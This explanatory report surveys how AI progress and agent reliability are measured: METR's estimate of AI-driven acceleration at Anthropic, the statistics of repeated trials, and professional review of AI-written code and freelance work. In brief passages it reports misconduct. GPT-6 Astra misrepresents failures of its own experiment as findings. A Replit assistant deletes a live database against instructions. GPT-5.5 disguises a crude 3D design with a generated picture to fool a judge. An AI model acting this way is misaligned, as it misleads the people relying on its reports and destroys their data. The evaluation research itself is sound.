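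METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmark results into one number per model. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* gives the estimate as 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was less certain than that interval implies, and would not have been surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or 3.

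Anthropic had published an estimate of 1.7 with its Haiku 5.5 model. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR's estimate was higher because it included newer, unreleased Anthropic models. Testing only released models gives a lower bound on the capabilities the company has.

METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the change, and attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI, though with a lot of uncertainty. It gave little weight to informal polls in which staff said the newest internal model made them about 12 times as productive, because people answered with little thought and one person's faster work doesn't speed up a whole company by the same amount. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate real improvement. Progress between 2023 and 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would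 make the recent pace look more impressive.

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and it removed the majority of the evidence METR found most informative, so readers can't examine it. METR says in its notice that it was free to publish its overall conclusions about risk, and that much of the hidden evidence was open to several interpretations. It acknowledges that the public has to trust its judgement more than would be ideal. METR's staff disagreed on some points, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*.

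Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the cuts in a statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepts that they make METR's work harder to check, but argues that publishing what drives the speed-up would show other developers how to go faster. This is a serious reason, because publishing those details would increase the risk that METR was assessing. But a company that only wanted to protect its commercial lead would give the same reason. Letting a second group of auditors see the full text would help outsiders judge which motive applies, without revealing anything to competitors.

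### Declaring a threshold on expectation

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, includes a threshold for AI that dramatically accelerates AI research. *AI hallucinating misleading information*, a blog post on the August risk report, quotes the test for this threshold as "a doubling over pre-AI-assisted rates of progress".

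Anthropic approached this line over several months. In April 2026 its capability index was rising 1.86 to 4.3 times as steeply as before, according to a summary of the Mythos Preview system card in *Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP)*. The company credited human researchers with the jump and judged that the model had not reached the threshold, though with less confidence than for any earlier model. The people behind the advances had confirmed in interviews with the company that AI had not helped significantly. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* quotes Anthropic's admission that these interviews were its most direct evidence and the hardest to substantiate publicly.

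According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), Anthropic said in August that AI was making its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast. METR published its estimate of about double on 5 November. After reading the estimate alongside Anthropic's policy, Ajeya Cotra of METR thought the company had already crossed the threshold.

Five days later Anthropic amended the filing for its stock market listing and declared the threshold met. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, and said it was not relying on what it had observed from current ones. The policy allows this, since the threshold applies if the company either observes or expects such a speed-up.

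Cotra and Anthropic can both defend their positions with METR's numbers. The estimate of 1.9 is just under a doubling, and its interval extends well above and below that. If the threshold counts only the speed-up that comes from AI, which is 80% of the extra 0.9, the pace is about 1.7 times the old one. More measurement of the same kind would not have settled the disagreement soon.

Expectation is a sound basis for deciding on precautions, because safeguards take time to build and measurement takes time too. METR's assessment lasted 11 weeks, long enough for a company working at twice its old pace to make what used to be 22 weeks of progress. A company that waited for indisputable proof that its pace had doubled would probably be well past that point by the time it had the proof. Anthropic had also seen signs of further acceleration. By Anthropic's count, Claude led 26% of the company's AI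 research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February, although Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* adds that Claude was not fully autonomous in any area.

The declaration is poor evidence of what Claude can do today. It does not claim that Claude already doubles the pace of research, so anyone who cites it to show this is giving the model too much credit.

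A company's expectations are also hard to check, and its interests can easily distort them. The filing was for a sale of shares worth up to $64.4 billion, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026), and investors may like to hear that a company's product will soon speed up its own development. Securities law creates a competing pressure, because shareholders can sue a company that hides a known risk. Anthropic writes both the threshold and the forecast, and it issued five versions of its policy between February and July 2026. Anthropic once hoped that reaching an important threshold would create more consensus about the risks, but a forecast is unlikely to do that if outsiders can't see the evidence for it.

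Forecasts deserve more suspicion when developers use them to justify doing less. A developer that skips a test because the trend suggests the next model will be harmless may release a dangerous one. METR's finding that the pace at Anthropic had doubled within a year is a reason to distrust trends used this way.

Anthropic could make its expectation testable without revealing how it trains its models. METR saw the company's forecasts for a future model's scores. If Anthropic left a dated copy with METR and let it publish a comparison with the actual scores once the model was finished, outsiders would learn how accurate the company's forecasts are.

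## Repeated trials and the measurement of reliability

METR's time horizon is the length of task that a model completes half the time, but few businesses could hand work to a system that fails that often. They need to know whether a system that has done a job once will do it again, so testers have to give it the same job several times.

### At least once or every time

Suppose a model succeeds at a task with probability $p$ on each attempt, and the attempts are independent. The chance of at least one success in $k$ attempts is $1-(1-p)^k$, the formula that makes a demonstration with hidden failures look so good. Researchers call this pass@k. The chance of succeeding every time, written pass^k, is

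$$p^k.$$

If a model has a $p = 0.9$ chance of succeeding on each of $k = 8$ independent trials, it is almost certain to succeed at least once ($1 - 0.1^8 = 0.99999999$), but it has only a 43% chance of succeeding all eight times ($0.9^8 \approx 0.43$).

| Success rate per attempt | At least once in 8 | All 8 times |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 99.6% | 0.4% |
| 90% | Nearly 100% | 43% |
| 99% | Nearly 100% | 92% |

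Pass@k is the right measure when someone can recognise a success and discard the failures, as a mathematician can with a proof checker, or an attacker can by seeing which attempt got in. Pass^k is right when every attempt counts, as when eight customers each ask a company's agent for a refund. The values in the middle column are nearly the same for a model that fails half the time and one that fails once in a hundred, so a customer who needs the last column learns little from them.

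Both formulas assume that attempts are independent, and often they aren't. A model with an average of 90% might solve nine tasks out of ten every time and the tenth never. Eight attempts would then give 90% on both measures, because each task has the same result every time. Real models usually fall between this case and full independence, as GPT-5 did near its time horizon, where it always solved roughly a third of tasks, never solved another third and had mixed results on the rest. If it solved the mixed tasks half the time, four attempts would produce at least one success on 65% of all tasks and four successes on 35%. Applying the formulas to the overall average of 50% gives 94% and 6%.

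Using the average success rate across tasks exaggerates how much retries help and how badly the model does when it has to succeed every time. Testers can avoid both mistakes by calculating the figures for each task separately and then averaging them. Failures on different tasks can also share a cause. For example, if a supplier changes the format of its price list, an agent may get every order wrong that day.

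In *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation*, El Filali and Bedar (2026) argue that for agents this variation is signal rather than noise, since an agent that sometimes fails may be unacceptable even if its average performance is strong.

### Errors over many steps

The formula $p^k$ also gives the chance of completing a single long task with $k$ steps that all have to go right. An agent that gets 99% of its steps right has a 37% chance of completing 100 steps without a mistake ($0.99^{100} \approx 0.37$). To have a 90% chance, it could average only about one mistake per 950 steps.

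Fortune (2025) quotes Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, comparing a 1% error rate over 5,000 steps to compound interest. He said that by the end, whether the answer is right is "random". If any single mistake made the final answer wrong, the result would be much worse than random, because the chance of completing 5,000 steps without a mistake is practically zero.

But agents can recover from many mistakes, so the errors that matter most are the ones they don't notice. A coding agent that misspells a file name, for example, gets an error message and tries again. If an agent notices and repairs nine out of ten of its mistakes, its effective error rate falls from 1% to 0.1% per step, and its chance of finishing 100 steps correctly rises from 37% to 90%.

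*AI agents are getting more capable, but reliability is lagging* (Kahn, 2026) gives a medical example in which one AI tool reads mammograms with 90% accuracy, another transcribes the doctor's examination with 85% accuracy, and a third uses both outputs to make a diagnosis with 97% accuracy. The article puts their combined accuracy at 74%, the product of the three figures, and concludes that one in four patients might get a wrong diagnosis. This calculation assumes that errors are independent and that any error makes the diagnosis wrong. But a transcription mistake may have nothing to do with the diagnosis, and a clear image could be enough for a correct diagnosis despite a garbled note. The true figure could also be lower than 74% if bad images and bad notes tend to come from the same difficult patients and the diagnostic tool performs poorly with both. Finding the true figure requires testing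 the whole chain.

### What a clean record proves

An agent may go through a long trial without a single failure. Let $q$ be its true failure rate. The chance of $n$ clean trials in a row is $(1-q)^n$, and the 95% upper bound is the value of $q$ that makes this chance 5%:

$$(1-q)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad n\ln(1-q) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3.$$

For small $q$, $\ln(1-q)$ is close to $-q$, so

$$q \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

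By the rule of three, if an agent completes n trials without a failure, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about 3/n. After 300 trials with no failure, the evidence therefore supports only the claim that the rate is below 1%. The true rate may be far lower, but an agent that failed 1% of the time would still get through 300 trials without a failure about once in 20 attempts. A single failure in the 300 raises the bound to about 1.6%. With very few trials the approximation is poor, and it is better to solve the exact equation, (1 − p)^n = 0.05, for the bound p. Five runs without a failure, for example, are compatible with a failure rate as high as 45%.

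*New Paper* (Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan) argues that agents working alone where the stakes are high need an accuracy of 99.9% to 99.999%. By the rule of three, showing this with 95% confidence takes 3,000 trials without a failure at the lower level and 300,000 at the higher. The trials can run in parallel, but a person or program has to grade each one, and a new model needs a new set of trials.

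The trials also have to resemble the intended use. An evaluator who runs each of ten tasks 30 times has 300 trials and learns a lot about those ten tasks, but very little about other tasks.

### Measuring the reliability of agents

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues), first released as a preprint in February 2026, is the most thorough attempt to measure agent reliability. It borrows four dimensions from aviation, nuclear power and other safety-critical fields, and divides them into twelve metrics.

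| Dimension | Question | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Does the agent get the same result, by similar steps and at similar cost? | Five runs of every task |
| Robustness | Does it cope when conditions change? | Reworded instructions, altered data formats, and tool faults injected with a probability of 20% |
| Predictability | Can it tell when it has probably failed? | The agent rates its confidence from 0 to 100 after each task |
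| Safety | How often does it break rules, and how much harm results? | Another language model reads the logs |

The overall score is the average of the first three. Rabanser and colleagues report safety separately because an average could hide the disasters caused by an agent that behaves well 99% of the time.

The final version tests 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two benchmarks. GAIA tests a general assistant on tasks such as finding facts on the web and working with files, and Rabanser and colleagues used 165 of them. τ-bench simulates an airline's customer service, where the agent changes bookings and issues refunds. Other researchers had found errors in 24 of its 50 airline tasks, so Rabanser and colleagues used the remaining 26. Faulty answer keys are a particular problem here because they make an agent that is confident and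 correct look overconfident.

If an agent succeeds on a fraction $\hat{p}$ of its runs at a task, its outcome consistency for that task is

$$(2\hat{p}-1)^2.$$

An agent scores 1 if it succeeds on all five runs, 0.36 if it succeeds on four, and 0.04 if it succeeds on three. It also scores 1 if it fails all five, because the metric measures only consistency.

In Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the least accurate agent succeeds on 17% of tasks and has a reliability score of 0.69. The most accurate succeeds on 80% and scores 0.85 for reliability, but another agent has the highest reliability score, 0.87. Over time, reliability rose moderately on τ-bench, a customer service benchmark, and hardly at all on GAIA. *What makes AI Agents Reliable?*, a blog post by the company causaLens, reports that in the preprint, accuracy on GAIA rose by 0.21 a year and reliability by 0.03.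 Kahn reports the same sevenfold gap but attributes it to τ-bench, apparently by mistake.

Agents mostly recovered from technical faults such as tool timeouts, but several did markedly worse when the instructions were reworded. This fits the earlier point about repair, since an agent gets an error message when a tool fails but not when it misunderstands an instruction. Newer models were better at estimating their overall success rate, but on GAIA they were no better at telling which of their answers were wrong, and some were worse. Small models were often at least as consistent as large ones, possibly because a large model knows more ways to approach a task.

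The gap between accuracy and reliability comes partly from their scales. Reliability started at 0.69, so it had little room to rise. From the least to the most accurate agent, accuracy closes about three-quarters of the distance to a perfect score, and reliability closes about half. Nearly four-fifths of that rise in reliability comes from predictability. Consistency rises only from 0.72 to 0.77, but this understates the improvement for users. An agent that used to fail a task every time and now succeeds every time gains nothing in outcome consistency, although its pass^k goes from 0 to 1.

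Outside readers also found a mistake in the preprint. Its formula scored any task as zero unless all five runs agreed, so the published range of 30% to 75% for outcome consistency was in effect the share of tasks with five identical outcomes. On the corrected scale, the agents score between 0.55 and 0.87. Princeton University also reports closing several ways agents could reach GAIA's answers, including copies on the web and a file that held the correct answer next to the question.

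#### Will capable models become reliable anyway?

Rabanser and colleagues argue that accuracy guarantees consistency only when a model is always right, and current models are far from that on realistic tasks. Until then, two agents with the same accuracy can differ in how predictably they fail. If an agent always fails on the same kinds of request, the company can find those requests and send them to a person, but it can't do this for an agent that fails at random.

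The reply is right about the two agents, but the objection is stronger than it suggests. An agent with average accuracy $a$ can't have an outcome consistency below $(2a-1)^2$. At 80% accuracy that minimum is only 0.36, so the agent can still behave very erratically, but it rises to 0.81 at 95% and 0.96 at 99%. High accuracy therefore guarantees high consistency well before accuracy reaches 100%. That is still too late for some uses, since an agent that is right 99% of the time fails one customer in a hundred.

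Rabanser and colleagues point out that extending their preprint's trend in a straight line would give perfect reliability in three years. They don't believe this projection, because they expect going from 99% to 99.9% to be about as hard as going from 90% to 99%. That expectation is also unproven. The newest models in the study, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, already have several successors, and its 26 airline tasks are too few to detect small improvements. The results are therefore weak evidence about how reliable the best agents are in December 2026, though they are good evidence that accuracy and reliability can diverge.

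On a fixed budget, running each task more times means testing fewer tasks. A tester with 500 runs can try 500 tasks once each, which gives a better estimate of average accuracy, or 100 tasks five times each, which shows whether failures are consistent or random. In draft guidance on benchmarks, the US standards agency NIST treated the number of runs mainly as a matter of cost and statistical uncertainty. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) asks the agency to make repeated runs a basic requirement instead.

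### Humanity's First Exam

In November 2026, Google researchers introduced a test of questions that most people find easy, whereas most benchmarks get harder as models improve. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) describes 544 questions in 136 families of four close variants. In one question, the model must count the coffee mugs at the front of a picture that have no steam rising from them. In another, it must name the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

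Kelly and colleagues tested 18 models. The best five answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try, and all five solved every family of related variants at least once in four attempts. When a model had to be right consistently, across both repeated attempts and variants, the five averaged 85.8%, with a range from 80.5% to 92.4%. Much of the drop follows from arithmetic, because a model that is right 97% of the time gets even four independent answers all correct only 89% of the time. Across all 18 models, the gap between solving a family at least once and solving it consistently ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points.

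Models should make fewer errors on easy requests in general than they did on these questions, because of how the questions were chosen. Kelly and colleagues let a question start a family only if at least one of five models had got it wrong at least once in four tries, and they also looked for questions on which a failure would seem absurd.

Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. Giving a model more time to reason helped much less with these than with text and symbols, perhaps because a model that has misread a picture goes on reasoning from the wrong facts. The 73% partly reflects how many visual questions the exam contains. However, *HumanSightBench* (2026), a separate benchmark of 2,876 visual questions that are easy for people, also found consistent weaknesses. A company that wants an agent to read labels or count stock from photographs should test it on those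 tasks, whatever the model scores on graduate-level science.

### Using an unreliable system

Rabanser and colleagues used one harness for each benchmark. An outside review of the paper, posted on PREreview, points out that in practice people make agents reliable mainly by changing the harness, adding retries, fallbacks and human approval steps. An unreliable model can be part of a dependable system if something catches its failures with little effort.

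The cost of retrying is easy to estimate. If an attempt costs $c$, checking it costs $v$, and attempts succeed independently with probability $p$, each good result costs on average

$$\frac{c+v}{p}.$$

Suppose each attempt costs \$2, checking it takes \$10 worth of a person's time, and doing the job by hand costs \$60. A model that succeeds half the time costs \$24 per good result. At a success rate of 15%, the cost rises to \$80, so doing the job by hand is cheaper. If a computer could check each attempt for a few cents, even the 15% model would cost only about \$14 per good result.

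The calculation assumes a perfect checker. Suppose the checker accepts every correct result but also 5% of wrong ones. If the model succeeds 90% of the time, about 0.6% of the accepted results are wrong. If it succeeds 30% of the time, about 10% are wrong, because many more wrong results reach the checker. Software tests that check too little, like some of those in SWE-Bench Pro, also accept wrong results.

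Retrying does not help when the first failure does the damage. Rabanser and colleagues cite an AI assistant from the coding company Replit that deleted a live database despite instructions not to. Such an action needs approval beforehand or a backup that makes it reversible.

A company could also accept the answers the agent is confident about and send the rest to staff. This works only if the agent is more confident when it is right than when it is wrong. On τ-bench, most models' confidence did not help identify which tasks they had got right, and only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 did modestly better. The method worked somewhat better on GAIA.

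Rabanser and colleagues believe human review explains why programmers widely adopted coding assistants that make mistakes. They judge that an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant but is unacceptable working alone. But the reviewer must be able to spot the mistakes. When Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told a customer that he could claim a bereavement discount after travelling, the airline argued that he should have checked elsewhere. A Canadian tribunal rejected this argument and ordered the airline to pay.

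In one university course, staff reviewed only the grades that students disputed. *Explain Your Code* (2026) describes an AI examiner that questioned 247 students about their own programs in 546 sittings, with no staff in the room and no human check before it recorded a grade. Students could appeal to teaching assistants, who read the transcript and the code. Running the system took an assistant about 40 hours over the semester, plus two to three hours per exercise to review the topics, while a human examiner would have spent about 146 hours on the sittings alone.

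The students filed 23 appeals over 461 graded results, and 13 of the appeals came from one recurring error. Staff could correct that error for every affected student with one fix, whereas 13 independent errors would have needed 13 separate fixes. The appeals don't measure the error rate, because students have little reason to appeal a grade that is too high. Staff could estimate the error rate by regrading a random sample that includes students who did not appeal. If all 60 grades in such a sample were correct, the rule of three would put the rate below about 5%, with 95% confidence.

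## Finished work judged by professionals

Evaluators can test an AI system by giving it a real commission, with the instructions and files a person would get, and asking people who know the work whether they would accept the result. These reviewers apply the standard they would use for a colleague, as a teaching assistant does when regrading an AI examiner's marks.

An automatic test can check only what someone has turned into a rule. It can show whether a bug is fixed, but not whether the next programmer will understand the fix, or whether an advertisement is good or embarrassing.

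### Code changes that pass the tests

SWE-bench Verified uses automatic tests to decide whether a model has solved a real programming problem. In March 2026 METR published a study of whether the software projects would want the solutions. Four active maintainers, who decide which changes a project accepts, reviewed 296 AI-written changes. Two work on the machine-learning library scikit-learn, one on the documentation generator Sphinx, and one on the testing tool pytest.

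The changes came from five models, the oldest an early version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the newest Claude Sonnet 4.5. Of the 296 changes, 265 passed the automatic tests. The other 31 failed, and METR used them to check whether the tests reject good work. It found only one such case among 27 problems, so its main analysis assumes that the maintainers would reject every change that failed.

The maintainers did not know which changes an AI had written. They reviewed each one on GitHub, as they normally would, and accepted it or asked for revisions and gave a reason. METR mixed in 47 human-written changes that the projects had actually accepted.

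The models scored 24 points lower on average when graded by the maintainers than when graded by the tests. The maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI-written changes that passed the tests. Some of the rejected changes did not fix the problem or broke other parts of the software, while others worked but were badly written or ignored the project's conventions.

#### Correcting for strict reviewers

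The 24 points include a correction, because the maintainers also accepted only 68% of the human changes (32 of 47). Without it, the AI would take the blame for the reviewers' strictness. METR therefore divides each model's acceptance rate by the human one:

$$\text{corrected score} = \frac{\text{acceptance rate}}{0.68}.$$

If the maintainers accept a model's changes for 34% of the problems, its corrected score is 50%. Before the correction, the average gap was 35 points.

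The corrected score of 50%, which is 34% divided by 68%, assumes that the maintainers reject sound AI changes as often as sound human ones and never accept a bad change. If they accepted 10% of bad changes, and the model wrote a sound change for a share $g$ of the problems, they would accept $0.68g + 0.1(1-g)$ of its changes. That equals 34% when $g$ is about 41%, so 50% would be too high.

The 68% baseline is also uncertain. It comes from only 47 human changes, so the true rate could easily be 13 points higher or lower, and METR's error bars don't include this uncertainty. An AI acceptance rate of 34% would be corrected to 62% with a baseline of 55%, and to 42% with a baseline of 81%. Some maintainers may also have recognised the human changes, which are part of their own projects. If that made them more lenient, the baseline is too high and the corrected AI scores are too low.

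#### No second draft

The study's most important limit is that the agents had no chance to revise. Human contributors usually make the changes a maintainer requests and resubmit their work, but the study counted such a request as a final failure for the agents. METR thinks better instructions could resolve many of the complaints about quality, and it does not claim that the agents lacked the ability to satisfy the maintainers.

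The review also differed from real life in smaller ways. The maintainers couldn't run their projects' usual automatic checks, but METR asked them to overlook missing tests, which favoured the agents.

Subtracting 24 points from any coding score would be a mistake, because the study covered 95 of the benchmark's 500 problems, the gap ranged from 18 points on scikit-learn to 43 on pytest, and the newest model it tested is now more than a year old. METR also found that the maintainers' acceptance rate was rising about 10 points a year more slowly than the test scores, but most of that difference disappears when the analysis includes only models that were the best available when released.

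Time horizons also depend heavily on who or what judges the work. METR estimated Sonnet 4.5's time horizon at about 50 minutes if success means passing the tests, and about 8 minutes if the maintainers have to approve the work. Both figures are rough because most of the benchmark's problems are of similar length.

### The Remote Labor Index

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) collects 240 freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation, audio and product design, where work is much harder to test automatically than in programming. The Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, built the index with the data company Scale AI. Most of the projects came from freelancers on Upwork, who sold the researchers samples of their past work. Each project includes a brief, the files needed for the job and the professional's finished version. The median project took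 11.5 hours and cost $200, and the longest took over 100 hours.

Three people independently compare the AI's version of a project with the professional's. Each decides whether the AI's version meets the brief at least as well and whether a reasonable client would accept it. The majority verdict decides whether the project passes, and the share of projects that pass is the *automation rate*. Mazeika and colleagues first tried detailed checklists, but found that a design could satisfy the items and still look unprofessional.

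The best agent in October 2025, Manus, had an automation rate of 2.5%, or six of 240 projects. These were mostly cheap projects, worth $1,720 of the almost $144,000 total, or 1.2%. Across all the agents, 46% of the work was of poor quality, 36% was incomplete and 18% had corrupt or unusable files, with some overlap. Some videos were too short, such as 8 seconds instead of 8 minutes. The successes included logos, sound effects and written reports.

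#### From 2.5% to about 16%

By July 2026 the best score had risen to 16.1%, Clark (2026) reported in *Import AI 464*. Claude Fable 5 achieved that score, but the evaluators had covered only 218 of the 240 projects before the US government restricted access to the model, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*.

The 22 missing projects matter little, because even if Fable 5 had failed them all, its score would still be well above the 8.3% of the runner-up, Claude Opus 4.8. Fable 5's rate of 16.1% on 218 projects means 35 successes. Failing the other 22 would make its score 35 out of 240, or 14.6%, and completing them all would make it 57 out of 240, or 23.8%.

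The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* now gives Fable 5's score as 15.8%, or 38 of 240 projects. If the earlier verdicts didn't change, the model completed three of the 22 projects that were missing earlier. The standard error is about 2.4 points, so any true rate from 11% to 20% is plausible. Opus 4.8 completed 20 projects and GPT-5.5 completed 15, a difference that could be due to chance.

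Part of the rise came from a better set-up rather than better models. Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* gives the original budget as $30 per project. In the new tests it was $50, or $150 for Fable 5, whose tokens cost more. Each agent had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional applications and a second AI agent that criticised each draft so it could be improved. This is closer to how a serious customer would use the models, but it makes it impossible to tell how much of the rise from 2.5% came from the models themselves.

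Anthropic has since released Fable 5.2, which it says improves on coding, reasoning and vision (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). Many of the projects require an agent to inspect its own drawings or video, so the July score of 15.8% probably understates what the best models can do in December.

The automation rate is also not the share of all freelance work that AI could take over. Mazeika and colleagues left out jobs that involve talking to the client or working in a team, which are probably harder for an agent. AI is good at programming, but they also left out back-end work because the judges couldn't easily inspect it in a web browser.

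The Center for AI Safety found that the agents' success does not fall as projects get longer, contrary to what one might expect from METR's time horizons. The agents can't transcribe a piece of music, which a professional can do quickly, but they finish in minutes some digital art that would take a person hours. A time horizon measured on programming tasks is therefore a poor guide to which freelance jobs an agent can do.

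### Epoch AI's own jobs

Epoch AI tested whether AI could replace its staff, because it knows exactly what it expects of them. Mantell and Stewart (2026) describe the 11 tasks in *The Epoch Brief*. They cover five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on data centres, and research project design. Six models each received roughly the background a new employee would get, plus a workspace and a Google account. They had one attempt at each task and no human help.

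Epoch AI graded the models' work on a rubric listing the requirements an employee's work would have to meet. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch AI could hand the task over to the model. The best two models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65% (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). Epoch AI would have rejected every piece of work or sent it back for revision.

Hong and colleagues warn that a score of 65% does not mean AI is 65% of the way to automating the work, since the models may have met the easier requirements. Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models but gave them so few tokens that 22% of the runs couldn't return an answer, then presented these failures as a key finding about the models. Its report could still have passed a check for whether it had a method, results and a conclusion.

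Epoch AI removed the task of making a basic chart from its test because Fable 5.1 usually makes an acceptable one at the first attempt, and the organisation now partly automates that work. Removing the task was reasonable for a test of what AI still can't do, but it means the results understate how useful AI is to the organisation. If Epoch AI keeps removing tasks once AI can do them, it could go on reporting that no model meets its standard while AI takes over more of the organisation's work.

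*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), published in November, reported on six models, including newer ones from Anthropic and OpenAI. Again, none met the standard for employees on any task, although two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analysing a data centre. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Fable 5.2, even though the two roughly tie on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). A month earlier, GPT-6 Astra was three points ahead of Fable 5.1 on the ECI, but the two tied on Epoch AI's tasks.

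An employer choosing between two models with similar ECI scores should therefore try both on its own work. The 17-point gap is an imprecise measure of the difference, though. If the November test also had 11 equally weighted tasks, a lead of about 62 points on only three of them would produce the whole gap. With a single attempt at each task, luck could also have a large effect on the scores.

The two models rank in the opposite order on Agents' Last Exam, another test of professional work. OpenAI reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 5.5 points higher than Fable 5.2, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026), although Fable's score covered only 113 of the 122 tasks. The outcomes of these tasks are easy to verify, whereas Epoch AI's tasks depend more on judgement and taste, which may be where Fable 5.2 is stronger.

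### Whose standard

The three studies all ask whether a professional would accept the work, but they give that question different meanings.

| | METR | Remote Labor Index | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work | Repairs to 95 software problems | 240 freelance projects | 11 staff tasks |
| Judge | The project's maintainers | Trained evaluators in the role of a client | The employer |
| Standard | Ready to become part of the project | At least as good as a professional's version | Every requirement for an employee |
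| Chance to revise | None | After comments from an AI critic (2026 tests) | None after grading |

A maintainer may have to maintain code for years and has good reason to reject a repair that works but is hard to read, though someone who needs a script for one afternoon might happily use the same code. METR's result is therefore a poor estimate of how often AI-written code works, but a good guide to what maintainers would have faced if agents had submitted their first drafts. METR also notes that maintainers' standards may shift as agents write and review more of the code.

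In METR's study, maintainers accepted 68% of the human code changes, so even good professional work doesn't score 100%. The Remote Labor Index has no such baseline, because the one professional version of each project serves as the reference. Nobody knows how often its judges would accept a second freelancer's work. If they also accepted 68%, Fable 5's score of 15.8% would be about 23% of the human rate.

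Mazeika and colleagues report that their judges agreed with each other 94.4% of the time. That is less impressive than it sounds, because nearly all the work failed. Two judges who each accepted 3% of the projects at random would agree on

$$0.97^2 + 0.03^2 \approx 94.2\%$$

of them. Better evidence comes from a separate exercise in which judges compared two AI versions and could prefer either one or call a tie. They agreed 57% of the time, against 33% by chance, and reached opposite verdicts in only 6% of cases. The researchers also checked every AI success again, so few of the passes are likely to be mistakes. They expect agreement to fall as the agents' work gets more complex.

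The judges may also have spent too little time on some projects. They took an average of 11 minutes to reach a verdict, and half of the projects had taken a professional more than 11 hours. Eleven minutes is plenty for an 8-second video, but a wrong measurement in a good-looking floor plan is much easier to miss.

### Work that is nearly good enough

An all-or-nothing standard suits a customer who wants to hand over a job and not look at it again, but it can miss a lot of work that would be useful to someone willing to finish the job.

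Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1* reports both a pass rate and a score with partial credit. The leading agent, which runs on Gemini 4 Carbon, passes 45.9% of the tasks but scores 77.4% with partial credit. If a pass counts as 100%, the agent averages about 58% on the tasks it fails. The two measures can also rank models differently, as when Claude Opus 5.5 passes slightly more tasks than GPT-6 Astra but scores lower with partial credit.

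Partial credit is not the same as time saved. Suppose a freelancer has an 11.5-hour project, and needs one hour to check an AI's draft and another four to finish it if it is usable. A usable draft saves 6.5 hours, while an unusable one wastes an hour. If $u$ is the share of drafts that are usable, trying the AI first saves time on average when

$$6.5u > 1-u,$$

which means when $u$ is above about 13%. An agent with an automation rate of zero could therefore still be worth using. The hours are invented, and neither the automation rate nor Epoch AI's rubric score provides the real ones, because neither study timed people as they finished the agents' work.

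METR asked its maintainers how close each change was to being acceptable. Under a looser standard, where 80% of the way was enough, the agents' corrected scores were still only about half of their test scores. The looser standard also raised the share of human changes that passed from 68% to about 85%, so strictness about final details doesn't explain why the agents did worse than people. But the all-or-nothing verdict did hide some progress between models. Claude Opus 4's changes were approved hardly more often than Claude 3.7 Sonnet's, but many more of its failures were only about code quality.

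For some work, partial credit would be misleading. On Harvey LAB, a benchmark of legal tasks, a submission gets no credit on the main measure if it contains a serious factual error such as an invented citation, IBTimes UK reports. If a lawyer files a brief with one invented case, the accuracy of the other nineteen does little to help. Astra's mistaken finding about its own experiment is similar, because a reader who trusted the finding would have been better off without the report.

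### Why AI judges have not replaced people

Professionals need roughly 137 hours to review a single model's 240 freelance projects, with three judges per project and about 11 minutes for each verdict. The Center for AI Safety therefore built an AI judge that opens and inspects both versions of a project and decides whether a client would accept the AI's. The center adjusted the judge's threshold until the average score for four older models matched the human verdicts, then tried the judge on two newer models.

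| Model | Human judges | AI judge |
|---|---|---|
| Four older models | 3.3% | About 3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 17.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 18.8% |

The AI judge ranked the models in nearly the same order as people did, so it could help a developer see whether a new version is better than the last. But it overestimated the new models' success rates by a factor of two to three. An evaluator who relied on it would overrate a system just after launch, when there are few human judgments to correct the error.

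A bathroom design by GPT-5.5 shows how poor work can fool a judge. The client wanted a realistic picture of the redesigned room. The model's 3D design was crude and malformed, so it made an attractive picture with an image generator instead. To notice this, a judge has to open the 3D file and examine the shapes, and current agents are still bad at operating that kind of software. Older models probably fooled the judge less often because their work looked bad even at a glance.

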